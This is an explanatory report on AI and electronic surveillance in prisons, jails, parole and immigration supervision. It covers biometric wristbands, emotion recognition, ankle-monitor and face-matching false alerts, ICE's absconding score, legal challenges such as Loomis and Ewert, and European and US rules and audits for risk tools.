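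Allegheny County's *ACJ Partners with 4Sight Labs to Provide OverWatch Technology* lists heart rate, blood oxygen, sleep quality and stress levels among the band's measurements. A lawyer or an investigator might want to know how stressed someone was after an interview. Kabbas Azhar of EPIC warns that companies could sell such data to insurers or use it to train AI. 4Sight's founders say they don't mine data and they comply with American health privacy law. Kimery (2026), in *U.S. jails expand continuous biometric monitoring as data rules lag*, finds that the rules on consent, retention and reuse remain inconsistent.

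Some wristbands also track location. *This Surveillance System Tracks Inmates Down to Their Heart Rate* describes documents on a system from another company, Talitrix, for Fulton County Jail in Georgia. According to the documents, the system can record how long people spend in their cells or in visiting rooms. A 2023 work plan called for software that could keep designated people apart. That might protect someone from an attacker, but detecting a medical emergency doesn't require a permanent record of whom a person met. A jail could keep the health alerts and delete the movement history, or not collect that history at all.

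### Reading emotions from faces

LEO claims that Vision AI can recognise facial expressions that mean an attack may be imminent, and visual signs of severe depression or suicidal thoughts. Software can measure whether the corners of a man's mouth have turned down. Inferring that he is sad requires a dependable link between that movement and sadness, and inferring that he may harm himself requires a further link between sadness and self-harm.

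The link between how people look or sound and what they feel is weak. The ACLU describes a review of more than a thousand papers, commissioned by the Association for Psychological Science, which found no scientific support for the belief that a person's emotional state "can be readily inferred" from facial movements. People sometimes scowl when they concentrate or smile when they are afraid. The ACLU argues that voices are probably no easier to read, and Kao and Gillum found that quiet anger did not set off Louroe's detector.

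Ali's *How 188 inmates in Sharjah jail got help* reports that Sharjah's prison has used emotion recognition. Officials say the system analyses faces and gait to identify anger, sadness and frustration. It flagged 188 people, whom staff monitored and then summoned. One man said he was worried about his father's hospital bill and another about his children's school fees, and the prison arranged for a charity to pay. Officials also say that fights fell by 20% and that nobody died by suicide.

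Those two men got help, but many prisoners have money worries, and staff might have found as many who needed help by asking people at random. The prison could test this by interviewing another 188 people whom the cameras had not flagged. If a similar number needed help, the benefit would have come from the conversations and the charity, which the prison could offer without analysing anyone's face.

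## Ankle monitors and phone apps for people on parole, probation and immigration supervision

A false alert from an ankle monitor or phone app can send someone on parole back to prison for a technical violation that never happened. Agencies often present these tools as a way to lock up fewer people, but the tools also make it cheap to supervise people who would not have been locked up.

### From a signal to a violation

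In a hypothetical case, a man on parole must be at home from 9 pm to 6 am. His ankle monitor works out its position from satellite signals and sends it over the mobile network to a server, where software compares it with his address and curfew. At 11 pm a signal bounces off the building opposite, and the monitor wrongly places him 40 metres down the road. The software sends an alert to his officer. She can phone him, wait for the next position or report a violation. If she reports it, he may get a warning or a stricter curfew, or he may wait in jail for a hearing.

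A check-in app asks the person for a selfie, and software measures how closely the face resembles the one on file. The check-in fails if the similarity falls below a threshold, which can happen because someone else took the selfie or because the room was too dark.

Many false alerts have nothing to do with AI.

| Cause | What the officer sees | AI error? |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite signal bounces off a building | Man outside during curfew | No |
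| Battery dies or won't charge | No location | No |
| Phone freezes or has no signal | Missed check-in | No |
| Clerk enters the wrong curfew | Man outside during curfew | No |
| Software rejects the right person's face | Failed check-in | Yes, though poor light or a bad camera may contribute |
| Model overestimates the chance of absconding | High risk score | Yes |

A custodian that tests only its AI will miss the first four. Some of them have simple remedies. If a monitor reports its position every minute, it sends 1,440 positions a day, and if one in 1,000 wrongly puts the man outside, he sets off one or two false alerts a day. Software could wait for several outside positions in a row before sending an alert. That would filter out brief errors, but an error caused by a reflected signal can last as long as he sits in the same room, and a longer wait also delays the alert when someone really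 has left.

An ordinary computer fault can put many people in jail at once. In October 2010, a database at BI Incorporated, an American monitoring company, ran out of room, and the company could not send alerts about some 16,000 people for about 12 hours. The Associated Press reported that Wisconsin jailed about 140 sex offenders until tracking came back.

### Who is under electronic supervision

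The Vera Institute of Justice, an American research group, estimated that about 150,000 people were on electronic monitoring through the criminal justice system in 2021, and another 104,000 through ICE. The number monitored through ICE has since passed 180,000.

BI runs ICE's programme, which began as a pilot in 2004. BI's parent company, GEO Group, also runs detention centres (Daly, 2026, *ICE steps up surveillance of immigrants with increased electronic monitoring*). Most people in the programme use SmartLINK, an app that checks their face, voice and location (Documented, 2025). Hankinson (2025) told Congress in *Hankinson Written Testimony* that about 87% were on SmartLINK. Roughly half of those enrolled used their own phones, and BI gave the rest a device that runs only the app. Others in the programme wear a GPS ankle monitor or report by telephone, where software compares their voice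 with a stored voiceprint.

ICE has since moved many people to ankle monitors. It told staff in a memo of 9 June 2025 to fit them to everyone in the programme "whenever possible" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *ICE moves to shackle some 180,000 immigrants with GPS ankle monitors*, 2025). The number of wearers rose from 20,012 in the first count of the second Trump administration to 53,192 on 11 July 2026 (Kocher, *Over 50,000 People Are on ICE Ankle Monitors*, 2026). Scripps News reported that the monitors have become a significant source of revenue for GEO, whose chief executive told investors in August 2026 that the app was "far less expensive than the ankle monitors". Wearers told Daly that the monitors were glitchy and made it hard to find or keep work. One, a 21-year-old mother with no criminal record, had worn hers for almost two years.

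In England and Wales, 28,000 people wore electronic tags at the end of 2025, and the government wants to tag 22,000 more, according to the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Do We Want a High-Tech Future for the Probation Service?* The Ministry of Justice has also piloted phone check-ins in four probation regions. People record a short video of themselves, which AI uses to confirm their identity, and answer questions about their recent behaviour. The ministry said any attempt to thwart the identity check would trigger an "instant red alert", the Law Gazette reported.

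The Ministry of Justice's *Check in with your probation officer*, the official record of the tool, gives a more cautious account than the announcement. It says that the AI only checks identity and that a probation officer makes the final decision. It also warns that poor light or a badly placed camera can affect the result, and that accuracy may vary between demographic groups. An officer who has read only the announcement might take a failed match for an attempt to cheat.

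American parole and probation agencies use check-in apps too. Owens, Alem and colleagues at the University of Washington examined 16 Android apps in *Electronic Monitoring Smartphone Apps* (2022). They found that the apps contained many trackers, pieces of code that can pass information about users to other companies. In online reviews, users described the apps as invasive and often broken. People with bad experiences are more likely to write reviews, so the reviews can't show how often the apps fail. ICE says in *Tech and Privacy Questions* that its contract forbids the sale of SmartLINK data.

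### How often the devices are wrong

Independent audits of alerts are rare, and the best-known American figures are old. In 2013 the Los Angeles Times reported that an audit by Los Angeles County's probation department had found about one in four of its GPS devices faulty. Some had batteries that would not hold a charge, and others produced too many false alarms. The faults let people with violent records go untracked for days. Newer devices may be more reliable, but an agency can't know that without repeating the audit.

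The Wisconsin Center for Investigative Journalism reported in 2018 that people on the state's GPS monitors had gone to jail because the devices malfunctioned and sent false alerts. No national count shows how many people jailed for violating probation or parole are there because of a faulty device.

Face matching can fail by accepting an impostor or by rejecting the right person, and only the second error causes a false alert. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory, tested 189 algorithms. Wrong acceptances were often 10 to 100 times as common for some demographic groups as for others, while wrong rejections usually differed by less than a factor of three. The more widely quoted gap, in wrong acceptances, is thus a poor guide to false alerts. Biometric Update's *Cherry picking old stats undermines US border biometrics criticism* faults campaigners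 for citing the 2019 results after NIST updated the study in 2022.

NIST compared people by race, sex, age and country of birth. *Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition* (Cook, Howard and colleagues, 2019) measured skin tone itself, testing 11 commercial camera systems on 363 volunteers. Software gave lower similarity scores to two pictures of the same person when that person had darker skin, which makes a wrong rejection more likely. The effect almost disappeared with the most accurate system. Someone with dark skin who checks in on a cheap phone may therefore face a problem that a better camera would fix.

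ICE does not appear to have published SmartLINK's failure rate for any group. At American borders, face matching succeeded at least 97% of the time for every demographic group, according to ID Tech, a trade publication. If 1,000 people each checked in once a day, a 3% failure rate would mean 30 failed check-ins a day. SmartLINK may fail more often than that, because border officers have fixed cameras and better light than most people have at home.

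Some people also struggle to use the phone. In October 2026, UW News described a second University of Washington project, in which researchers ran workshops for people leaving prison. Yael Eiger said some of her students had perhaps used a pager before spending decades in prison. Many people also fell for scams by text, email or phone. The workshops did not test check-in apps, but someone who has never used a smartphone could easily miss a notification or trust a fake one. *Remote face-scanning in probation*, from the British charity Revolving Doors, adds that people who check in remotely lose contact with an officer who might notice that they need help.

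### An officer with five false alerts a day

In another hypothetical case, 1,000 people check in by phone every day, and the app wrongly fails one check in 200, producing five false alerts a day. Two more people really have skipped the check-in or asked a friend to do it, so the officer on duty has seven alerts. To clear one properly, she has to compare the photographs, phone the person and perhaps ask for another selfie, which takes 15 minutes. She has one hour for the alerts, and clearing all seven would take an hour and three-quarters.

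She clears four alerts and leaves three, about two of which are false. If she records those three as missed check-ins, she will add about 780 false violations to people's files in a year. If she closes them without checking, she will miss some real absences, perhaps including a man who has gone to find a former partner he used to beat. Leaving them until the next day is not much better, because by then nobody can show that a phone had frozen.

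The false alerts will probably not fall evenly. Perhaps 100 of the 1,000 people have old phones, or faces that the software matches badly, and fail one check in 40, while the other 900 fail one in 360. The total is still five a day, but people in the smaller group get about nine false failures a year each and everyone else gets about one. Nine failures look like defiance, and an agency that tightens supervision after three missed check-ins would mostly be punishing people because they have old phones or because the software matches their faces badly.

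Letting people try again immediately would help with random failures. If every attempt had an independent one-in-200 chance of failing, two in a row would happen once in 40,000 check-ins, or about once every 40 days in this group. But a second selfie taken with the same cracked camera in the same dark room will probably fail too. People in that situation need another way to check in, such as a video call with the officer.

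### ICE's absconding score

A false violation can also affect later decisions about a person. From February 2019, ICE used a model called the Hurricane Score to estimate, on a scale of 1 to 5, how likely people in its monitoring programme were to abscond. (This is separate from the Risk Classification Assessment, which ICE uses after an arrest.) According to the *AI Use Case Inventory* of the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, developers trained the model on closed cases, and its inputs included age and sex. Officers could consider the score when they reviewed how closely to supervise someone.

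The model's inputs also included how many violations a person had and how long they had been in the programme, according to a letter from Eric Hysen, a department official, quoted by Fortune (2024). So if a check-in failed in error and an officer recorded it as a violation, the score could rise. Mackler (2026), in *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance*, adds that the person's existing level of monitoring was an input. Closer supervision made a high score more likely, which could then justify supervising the person even more closely.

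More frequent checks also produce more false failures. At one false failure per 200 checks, someone who checks in weekly has one about every four years, while someone who checks in daily has nearly two a year. Moving someone from weekly to daily check-ins would make their record look worse even if they did everything ICE asked.

Hysen wrote that the score informed officers and did not make decisions. The inventory acknowledges that a wrong score could lead to stricter requirements and that people had no opportunity to appeal, but it gives no error rate. By July 2026 the department had listed the score as retired, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, guessed that the score had not helped officers as intended. It also became less useful once the 2025 memo told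 officers to fit ankle monitors whenever possible, because officers then had less need to choose who should get the closest supervision.

### Whether monitoring replaces detention

ICE calls its monitoring programme Alternatives to Detention. If monitoring replaced detention, most of the people monitored would otherwise be detained. The 2024 figures below come from Documented, and those for other dates come from TRAC, including its *ICE Immigration Detention* (2026). According to Morrissey's *ICE Is Putting Ankle Monitors on People Who Show Up* (2025), TRAC has warned that ICE's monitoring data may contain errors.

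| Date | In ICE detention | Monitored outside |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 30,001 | 343,038 |
| September and October 2024 | About 37,000 | About 179,000 |
| February 2026 | 68,289 | 179,991 |
| April 2026 | 60,311 | 180,701 |
| July 2026 | 65,765 | 183,181 |

Between late 2022 and autumn 2024, the number of people monitored fell by more than 160,000, while the number detained rose by only about 7,000. These changes don't cover the same people, since some will have left the country or won their cases and others entered the programme. But ICE had far too few beds to detain everyone it was monitoring in 2022, so most of them would have been free without the programme. In October 2024, another 7.4 million people with immigration cases were living outside detention with no electronic monitoring.

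By July 2026, the number of people in detention had since grown by more than three-quarters, while the number monitored had barely changed. When the number of detainees fell by about 8,000 between February and April 2026, the number monitored rose by only about 700. The growth in ankle monitors therefore reflects tighter supervision more than extra releases.

Individual cases fit the same pattern. In July 2026, after the government ended Temporary Protected Status for Haitians, which had let them live and work in the United States, it summoned hundreds of them to an office in Cincinnati. Many left wearing ankle monitors, Kocher reports. ICE could argue that it now had the power to detain them and that monitoring was milder. That argument is weaker when a judge has already ordered someone's release and ICE adds a monitor anyway. Lawyers are challenging that practice in court, according to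 Kocher's *This Is Really an Alternative Form of Detention* (2026). A separate class action, *M.O. v. Helland*, challenges the ankle monitor policy as a whole.

Supervision can lead to detention even when the person follows every rule. The 2025 memo moved people with deportation orders from virtual to in-person check-ins, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE expands use of ankle monitors for immigrants in Alternatives to Detention*. ICE has detained people at these check-ins. A federal court temporarily stopped ICE from re-detaining certain immigrants this way in two California counties, according to UCLA School of Law's *Federal Court Temporarily Halts ICE’s Unlawful Re-Detention Practice in San Diego*.

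The case that monitors replace imprisonment is stronger in criminal justice. Bales and colleagues estimated in a 2010 study of Florida that monitors kept about a third of the people on them out of prison, and that the other two-thirds would not have gone to prison anyway. The British government plans to tag everyone leaving prison for the period they would otherwise have spent inside. Under that plan, a tag replaces prison time for someone released early, but only adds supervision for someone who would have left on the same day anyway.

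Courts and regulators have asked custodians to justify this extra supervision. In 2015 the US Supreme Court held that attaching a GPS monitor to someone to track their movements is a search under the Constitution. Four years later North Carolina's highest court barred the state from automatically monitoring some repeat sex offenders for life, noting that the state had presented no evidence that monitoring worked. In 2024 Britain's data protection regulator found that the Home Office had broken the law in a pilot that tagged up to 600 migrants, because it had not properly assessed the intrusion into their privacy.

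### Reoffending and attendance

Monitoring looks most effective when researchers compare it with prison. In Argentina, courts assign cases to judges at random, and some judges use monitoring much more than others. Di Tella and Schargrodsky used those differences to compare similar people in *Criminal Recidivism after Prison and Electronic Monitoring* (2013). They found that monitoring people instead of jailing them cut the share later arrested by 11 to 16 percentage points. Part of the benefit may come from avoiding the harm that jail does, in which case release without a monitor might provide that part too.

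The Florida study found that people on monitors had a 31% lower risk of failure than people under ordinary supervision. Failure included technical violations and absconding as well as new crimes. The researchers adjusted for differences between the two groups, but the monitors were not assigned at random. In *Government announces plans to tag thousands of extra offenders*, British officials say that tags can cut reoffending by around 20%. One British scheme checks tagged burglars' locations against unsolved crimes. Police may therefore catch more of the crimes that tagged people commit, so a simple count of reoffending could understate the tag's benefit.

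In *Release, Detain, or Surveil?* (2023), the economist Roman Rivera studied electronic monitoring in Chicago's courts as an alternative to both release and detention. Compared with release, monitoring reduced missed court dates and low-level crime but led to new cases for breaking the conditions of release. Compared with detention, it allowed more minor misconduct before trial but improved defendants' case outcomes. Rivera concluded that monitoring is probably an adequate substitute for detention, but may not prevent enough serious crime to justify its use on people who would otherwise go free.

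Court attendance figures for immigrants are high with or without monitors. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2014 that people in the most closely supervised part of ICE's programme had attended over 99% of their scheduled court hearings. Eagly and Shafer's *Measuring In Absentia Removal in Immigration Court* (2020) found that 83% of all immigrants outside detention attended every hearing between 2008 and 2018. The gap between these figures doesn't measure the effect of monitoring, because the first is a share of hearings and the second a share of people. Someone with a 99% chance of attending each of five hearings has about a 95% chance of attending all five. ICE also chose whom to enrol, and may have preferred people who were likely to attend.

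Among immigrants with lawyers, 96% attended every hearing. Lawyers may not fully explain the high attendance, because people who expect to win may be more likely both to hire a lawyer and to turn up. ICE could test this by randomly offering some people a lawyer, some an app and some an ankle monitor, then comparing how many in each group come to court.

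## How people in custody can challenge automated decisions, and who inspects the systems

ICE gave people no way to appeal its absconding score. Most prisons have a complaints procedure, but to correct a score, a prisoner has to know that the score exists, find the mistake and show that it mattered.

Suppose a clerk at an American state prison copies a co-defendant's armed robbery into the file of a man who has never been violent. The software counts the robbery and rates him high risk instead of medium, and the parole board denies him parole.

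### Finding the mistake and showing that it mattered

Prisoners may not know that they have a risk score. A parole board may tell them only that their release would endanger the public. Dutch probation reports include the OxRec result, but *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* found that only one of the three Dutch probation organisations mentioned risk assessments in its privacy statement.

A prisoner who learns about his score next needs the list of answers used to calculate it. A journalist could request the prison's scoring rules under a public records law, but some states, including Michigan and Virginia, don't let prisoners use theirs. In Canada, by contrast, federal prisoners can ask to see the background information that the prison service collected about them and request corrections. If the service refuses a correction, it must attach a note to the file saying what the prisoner wanted changed.

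A wrong answer on a risk assessment form is the easiest error for a person in custody to prove, because he can compare the form with court records, but it is harder to prove that the error changed his rating. In *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017), legal scholar Rebecca Wexler describes how a New York parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez, who had an excellent record in prison but a high COMPAS score. He found a wrong answer on his form, but could not show how much it had raised his score because the company behind COMPAS kept the weights given to each answer secret.

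Vendors have a legitimate interest in stopping competitors from copying their work. A court can protect that interest and still let the prisoner's expert examine the formula by issuing a confidentiality order. But the prisoner must first file a lawsuit and then find an expert, and American courts seldom pay for experts in civil cases.

### Grievances and the Prison Litigation Reform Act

Congress passed the Prison Litigation Reform Act in 1996 to reduce frivolous lawsuits. The Act requires people in prisons and jails to complete every available step of the grievance process before they sue in federal court over prison conditions. In *Woodford v. Ngo* (2006), the US Supreme Court held that a late grievance does not satisfy this rule, so one missed deadline can end a case.

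In federal prisons, a prisoner has 20 days after a problem arises to file a formal complaint, and the warden has 20 days to answer. The prisoner then has 20 days to appeal to a regional director, who has 30 days to answer. After that, the prisoner has 30 days to appeal to the general counsel, who has 40 days to answer. The process takes 160 days if everyone uses the full time, and officials can extend their own deadlines.

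A 20-day limit on complaints suits problems that prisoners notice immediately, such as a broken toilet, better than errors in a formula. The coding errors in OxRec, for example, went unnoticed for seven years. Federal prisons can accept a late complaint, but the prisoner has to persuade staff that he has a good reason for the delay.

Prisoners don't have to complete a grievance process that officials make unavailable. In *Perttu v. Richards* (2025), a Michigan prisoner said a prison employee had destroyed his grievance forms. The Supreme Court held that a jury must decide such a dispute when it overlaps with the prisoner's main claim. This helps prisoners whom staff obstruct, but not those who didn't know the software was wrong.

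A prisoner who wins in court may gain little. The PLRA restricts damages for mental or emotional injury unless the prisoner was also physically injured or subjected to a sexual act, although courts disagree about how broadly this applies. When the prisoner wins only money, the act caps the legal fees the other side must pay at 150% of the award. If a jury awards a token $1 for an unlawfully recorded call, the lawyer can recover only $1.50 in fees, so few lawyers will take such a case.

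The grievance requirement makes sense for clerical errors, which a prison can correct in days. The man with the robbery error in his file may do best by sending in a copy of the court record. But the officer who handles his complaint usually can't change a vendor's formula, or even see it.

The PLRA doesn't cover people living at home on parole or probation, and courts have generally held that it doesn't cover immigration detainees in civil custody. They can sue without completing the process, but they still have to show that the decision broke the law. This is difficult for parole applicants because the Supreme Court held in *Swarthout v. Cooke* (2011) that even where state law creates a right to parole, the federal constitution requires little more than a hearing and a statement of reasons. A board can meet that requirement even if it relies on a wrong score.

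### Loomis and the secret formula

The best-known American ruling on a secret risk score concerns a criminal sentence. Prosecutors in Wisconsin said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk on all three scales, and a warning that the scores were not meant to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe a sentence should be. The judge cited the scores, along with the crime and Loomis's record, when he ruled out probation. He imposed six years in prison and five years of supervision.

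Loomis argued that he could not check whether the scores were accurate, because their developer, Northpointe, treated the weights as a trade secret. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), all seven justices of the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him. They reasoned that he had the same report as the judge, could check the 21 questions and answers it listed about his history, and could argue that other facts showed the scores were wrong.

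This reasoning helps the man with the incorrect robbery entry, because the mistake would appear on his list. It would not help someone whose score was calculated from correct answers with a wrong formula. For example, a Dutch prisoner could have confirmed all 13 of his OxRec answers and still received the wrong percentage.

Because the workings of COMPAS were secret, the justices also lacked facts about how it used gender. Loomis said that COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said that the tool only compared men with other men. The court did not establish who was right, but it still concluded that using gender made the scores more accurate.

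The court did limit how judges may use COMPAS. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, or be the deciding factor in judging whether someone can live safely under supervision. Judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Pre-sentence reports must include a warning to judges that the weights are secret, that scores describe groups rather than individuals, that some studies suggest a bias against minorities, and that nobody had yet validated the tool on people in Wisconsin.

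The reports must also say that COMPAS was not developed for sentencing. Its developer had said so, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016).

Those limits are hard to enforce because only the judge can know how much weight he or she gave a risk score. Loomis's judge named the score as one of his reasons for refusing probation, but later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without it, and the justices concluded that he had given it "little or no weight". The warnings are also of limited use, because a judge who reads that a score may overstate some people's risk doesn't learn by how much.

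The US Supreme Court asked for the federal government's views on the case in March 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, and later that year declined to hear it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's ruling against Loomis binds only Wisconsin courts. It may also offer little to people already in custody, because the court noted that the protections governing sentences may not apply to many routine prison decisions. A prisoner who disputes a security level could therefore be in a weaker legal position than Loomis was.

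### Ewert and the duty to test

Jeffrey Ewert, a Canadian prisoner, challenged his scores on different grounds. He is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, and had spent more than 30 years in medium and maximum security. In April 2000 he began filing grievances about psychological and risk assessment tools that researchers had developed and tested mainly on people who were not Indigenous. Prison staff considered the results when deciding his security level, temporary absences and parole.

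The Correctional Service of Canada, which runs the federal prisons, replied that it knew of no research validating the tools for Indigenous people. It promised to get an independent opinion but never did. In June 2005 it closed his grievance, saying it was reviewing its assessment tools. Two courts then dismissed his first legal challenge, partly because the review was under way. When a second case came to trial in 2015, there was no evidence that the service had finished the research.

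Ewert won part of his case 18 years after his first grievance. Canadian law requires the prison service to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about prisoners is as accurate as possible. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), seven of the nine Supreme Court judges held that this duty covers test results and risk scores as well as facts such as a date of birth. They ruled that the service had broken the law because it had known for years that the five disputed tools might be culturally biased and had done nothing to check. It had previously studied other tools for cultural bias and stopped using them on Indigenous prisoners.

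Ewert only had to show that the service had good reason to doubt the tools and had failed to take reasonable steps to test them, not that his scores were wrong. This matters for anyone challenging a score from prison, because the custodian holds nearly all the data that could prove an error.

Ewert's constitutional claims failed because he had not proved that the tools overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk or led to harsher treatment. His expert witness testified that the tools were susceptible to cultural bias, but could not say whether the bias was small or profound. Ewert won his claim under the prison law because the service had not done the research, but the lack of research also weakened his constitutional claims.

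Two judges would have dismissed the whole case. They read the duty as one of record-keeping. In their view, the service would have to correct Ewert's file if it recorded a 98th-percentile test score as 89th, but it would not have to investigate the test. They also asked how well a tool must predict before it counts as accurate, a question the majority left open. The majority said the service must at least research whether the tools work differently for Indigenous people, and might then have to change or abandon them.

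The court declared that the service had broken the law, but it did not cancel any decision about Ewert, who would have had to challenge each one separately. The Canadian Association of Elizabeth Fry Societies, which supports women in prison, complained that the court had left the research to the same service that had failed to do it for years, according to Nelligan Law's *Discrimination in Canada's prisons*.

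Some of the research was later done. Public Safety Canada's *Evaluation of Risk Assessment Tools for Indigenous Individuals*, described as a response to the case, concludes that there is now enough evidence to use Static-99R to assess Indigenous people's risk of sexual reoffending. Static-99R is a revised version of one of the five tools Ewert challenged. The evidence did not support using a related tool, Static-2002R. Custodians therefore know which of these two similar tools they can defend using, which they did not know when Ewert first complained.

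The Correctional Service of Canada's *Revalidation of the Custody Rating Scale for Indigenous Men Offenders* (2024) reports that the scale, which helps set a prisoner's first security level, still has predictive validity for Indigenous men. The scale was not one of the five tools Ewert challenged, and predictive validity addresses only part of his concern. PATTERN ranks Black men by risk reasonably well but overestimates their general reoffending. Similarly, a scale could rank Indigenous men correctly among themselves and still put too many of them in maximum security.

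### What European law requires of custodians

Loomis and Ewert both had to complain before anyone examined the tools used on them. The European Union's AI Act gives custodians and vendors duties that apply even if no one complains. Its definition of law enforcement includes bodies that carry out criminal penalties, so it covers prisons and probation services.

| Rule | Effect in custody | Applies from |
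|---|---|---|
| Ban on predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | A person must make a real assessment based on facts about the case | 2 February 2025 |
| Ban on emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Protects prison staff, but not a prisoner in a cell | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for high-risk systems, including reoffending scores | Testing, documentation, logs and human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
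| The same duties for systems that public bodies already use | Extra time for older tools such as OxRec | 2 August 2030 |

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Dutch inspectorate gave the 2030 date for OxRec before that amendment. An older system gets the extra time only if its design does not change significantly after the general deadline, which could discourage a custodian from replacing an outdated formula.

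Once the duties apply, a custodian will have to assign competent staff to oversee the system, monitor how it performs and keep its logs. Public bodies will also have to assess how it could affect people's rights before they first use it. Someone who faces a significant adverse decision based on a high-risk system's output will be able to ask for an explanation of the system's role, although national law can restrict this right. An explanation would help the man whose record wrongly lists a robbery to learn about his score and what influenced it.

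Whether the European ban on crime prediction applies to a system depends partly on the role of human judgement. In *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, the inspectorate concludes that OxRec falls under an exception despite using profiling to predict crime, because probation officers make the final assessment and do not rely on profiling alone. The exception would be harder to justify if officers simply copied the score. Louisiana's law lets a TIGER rating block parole without any human judgement, so it would come much closer to what the European ban prohibits.

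### Is OxRec AI at all?

The AI Act covers OxRec only if OxRec meets the act's definition of AI. The act does not require a system to keep learning, so the probation service's objection that OxRec does not do so fails. The more serious argument is about whether OxRec meets the definition's requirement of inference, the ability to work out from data how to produce an output.

The inspectorate says OxRec has this ability because a computer learned the tool's weights from the records of Swedish prisoners. Bijlsma and colleagues find this plausible but not settled. In OxRec's type of model, researchers decide in advance which factors count, and the computer only estimates how much each one counts. A neural network can also find combinations that nobody specified, for example that young people with many convictions form a separate risk group. A court could decide that only the neural network's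 kind of learning counts as AI. But computer scientists routinely call some equally simple methods machine learning, including one common in spam filters.

A broad definition of AI could bring ordinary statistics in medicine, education and banking under the act, while a narrow one would exclude a score that can affect someone's liberty, even though the act specifically names reoffending predictions as high-risk. The inspectorate's distinction is also hard to defend. It classed three tools for men accused or convicted of sexual offences as not AI because people had devised their scoring rules, but those rules came from statistical research too. Bijlsma and colleagues say the EU's Court of Justice will eventually have to decide how broad the definition is.

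A similar dispute could arise in Michigan, where Recidiviz says the new security classification does not use AI. Legislators could avoid the problem by writing duties for any formula that affects custody, whatever its method. European data protection law already requires a privacy assessment for high-risk profiling, whether or not the tool is AI. The inspectorate found that the probation service had not done one for any of its four risk tools.

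### The American memorandum and the Council of Europe's advice

The main US federal rules are in M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office. It defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had until April 2026 to test such systems, assess their impact, train the staff who use them and arrange human oversight. They must also offer human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. An agency must stop using a system that does not comply, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

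The memorandum presumes that law enforcement risk assessments of individuals are high-impact, but an agency such as the Justice Department, which runs the federal prisons, can decide otherwise if it documents its reasons. PATTERN seems to fit the definition of high-impact, because a prisoner's risk level affects how fast he earns credits towards early release. The department could more easily dispute that call monitoring fits, by arguing that the principal basis for any punishment is a staff member's review of the call, not the software's flag. If it took that position, prisoners would lose the memorandum's protections at the stage where most false alarms arise.

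The memorandum does not apply to state prisons or county jails, which hold most incarcerated Americans. It also does not give prisoners a right to sue when an agency ignores it.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted a recommendation in October 2024 on AI in prison and probation services. It says that these services should use AI only when necessary and proportionate, and should be able to explain how it works. It also says that people should be able to have a human review decisions that affect them, and warns against letting technology replace contact between staff and the people in their charge. The recommendation is not binding, but a prisoner's lawyer can cite it as evidence of what a careful custodian would do.

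### How known errors came to light

Investigators have found errors in custody systems by several routes, and what they found depended on what they could see.

| Who found it | System | What they needed | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate | OxRec | Source code, version history, usage data, interviews | Three coding errors and unsuitable weights |
| Journalists | COMPAS | Scores and later criminal records of over 7,000 people | False alarms were more common for Black defendants |
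| Lawyers | ICE's detention software | Records of ICE's decisions, obtained through the courts | ICE detained nearly everyone, including people rated low risk |
| Academics | RisCanvi | Records of 17,542 prison releases | The tool missed 84% of people who went back to prison |
| Prisoners | Ewert's five tools | Knowledge of whom developers had tested them on | No validation for Indigenous people |

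ProPublica's reporters measured COMPAS's false alarms without seeing its formula, by comparing scores with what people did later. This comparison cannot show why a score is wrong, because a programming mistake could produce the same pattern as a badly chosen risk factor.

Publishing a formula allows a different kind of check. Gijs van Dijck needed only OxRec's published description to raise his concern about its neighbourhood score. He could not have found the swapped formulas that way, because they existed only in the probation service's software. The junior justice minister told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, that she had learned the extent of the problems from the inspectorate's investigation.

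Lawyers can force a custodian to hand over records and make officials testify, but only if someone brings a case and keeps it going for years. Emily Hill and Jessica Wolfe argue in *Ewert v. Canada* that the prison system is so opaque that outsiders glimpse this kind of decision-making only through such cases. They represented Aboriginal Legal Services, which took part in the case.

Prisoners can notice errors that the data alone would not reveal. Some told Statewatch that their OASys files listed the wrong offences, which a researcher analysing the files would have treated as facts. Ewert needed no data to question the tools, and his custodian could not answer his question. His experience also shows that a custodian can easily ignore a prisoner who is right.

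An inspectorate with legal powers has the best access and doesn't have to wait for a victim to come forward. From January to October 2025, the Dutch inspectors read the code and design documents, studied training material and interviewed directors, programmers, privacy officers and probation officers. But this was their first investigation of algorithms, and it began about seven years after the probation service introduced OxRec. Many American states have no independent prison inspectorate that could do the same.

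### What an adequate audit would contain

An audit should start with the records. The auditor can draw files at random and compare each answer with court documents and the prisoner's own account. If 5% of files contain a serious mistake, a sample of 100 has a 99% chance of including at least one such file. If only one file in 1,000 contains a serious mistake, the chance is about 10%, so finding none in the sample does not rule out rare errors.

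The auditor then needs the software itself. A second programmer can code the published formula from scratch, run thousands of invented cases through both versions and investigate every difference. The cases have to cover every type of person the tool handles. A test of OxRec that used only short-term prisoners would have missed the swapped formulas, because another error cancelled out the swap for those prisoners.

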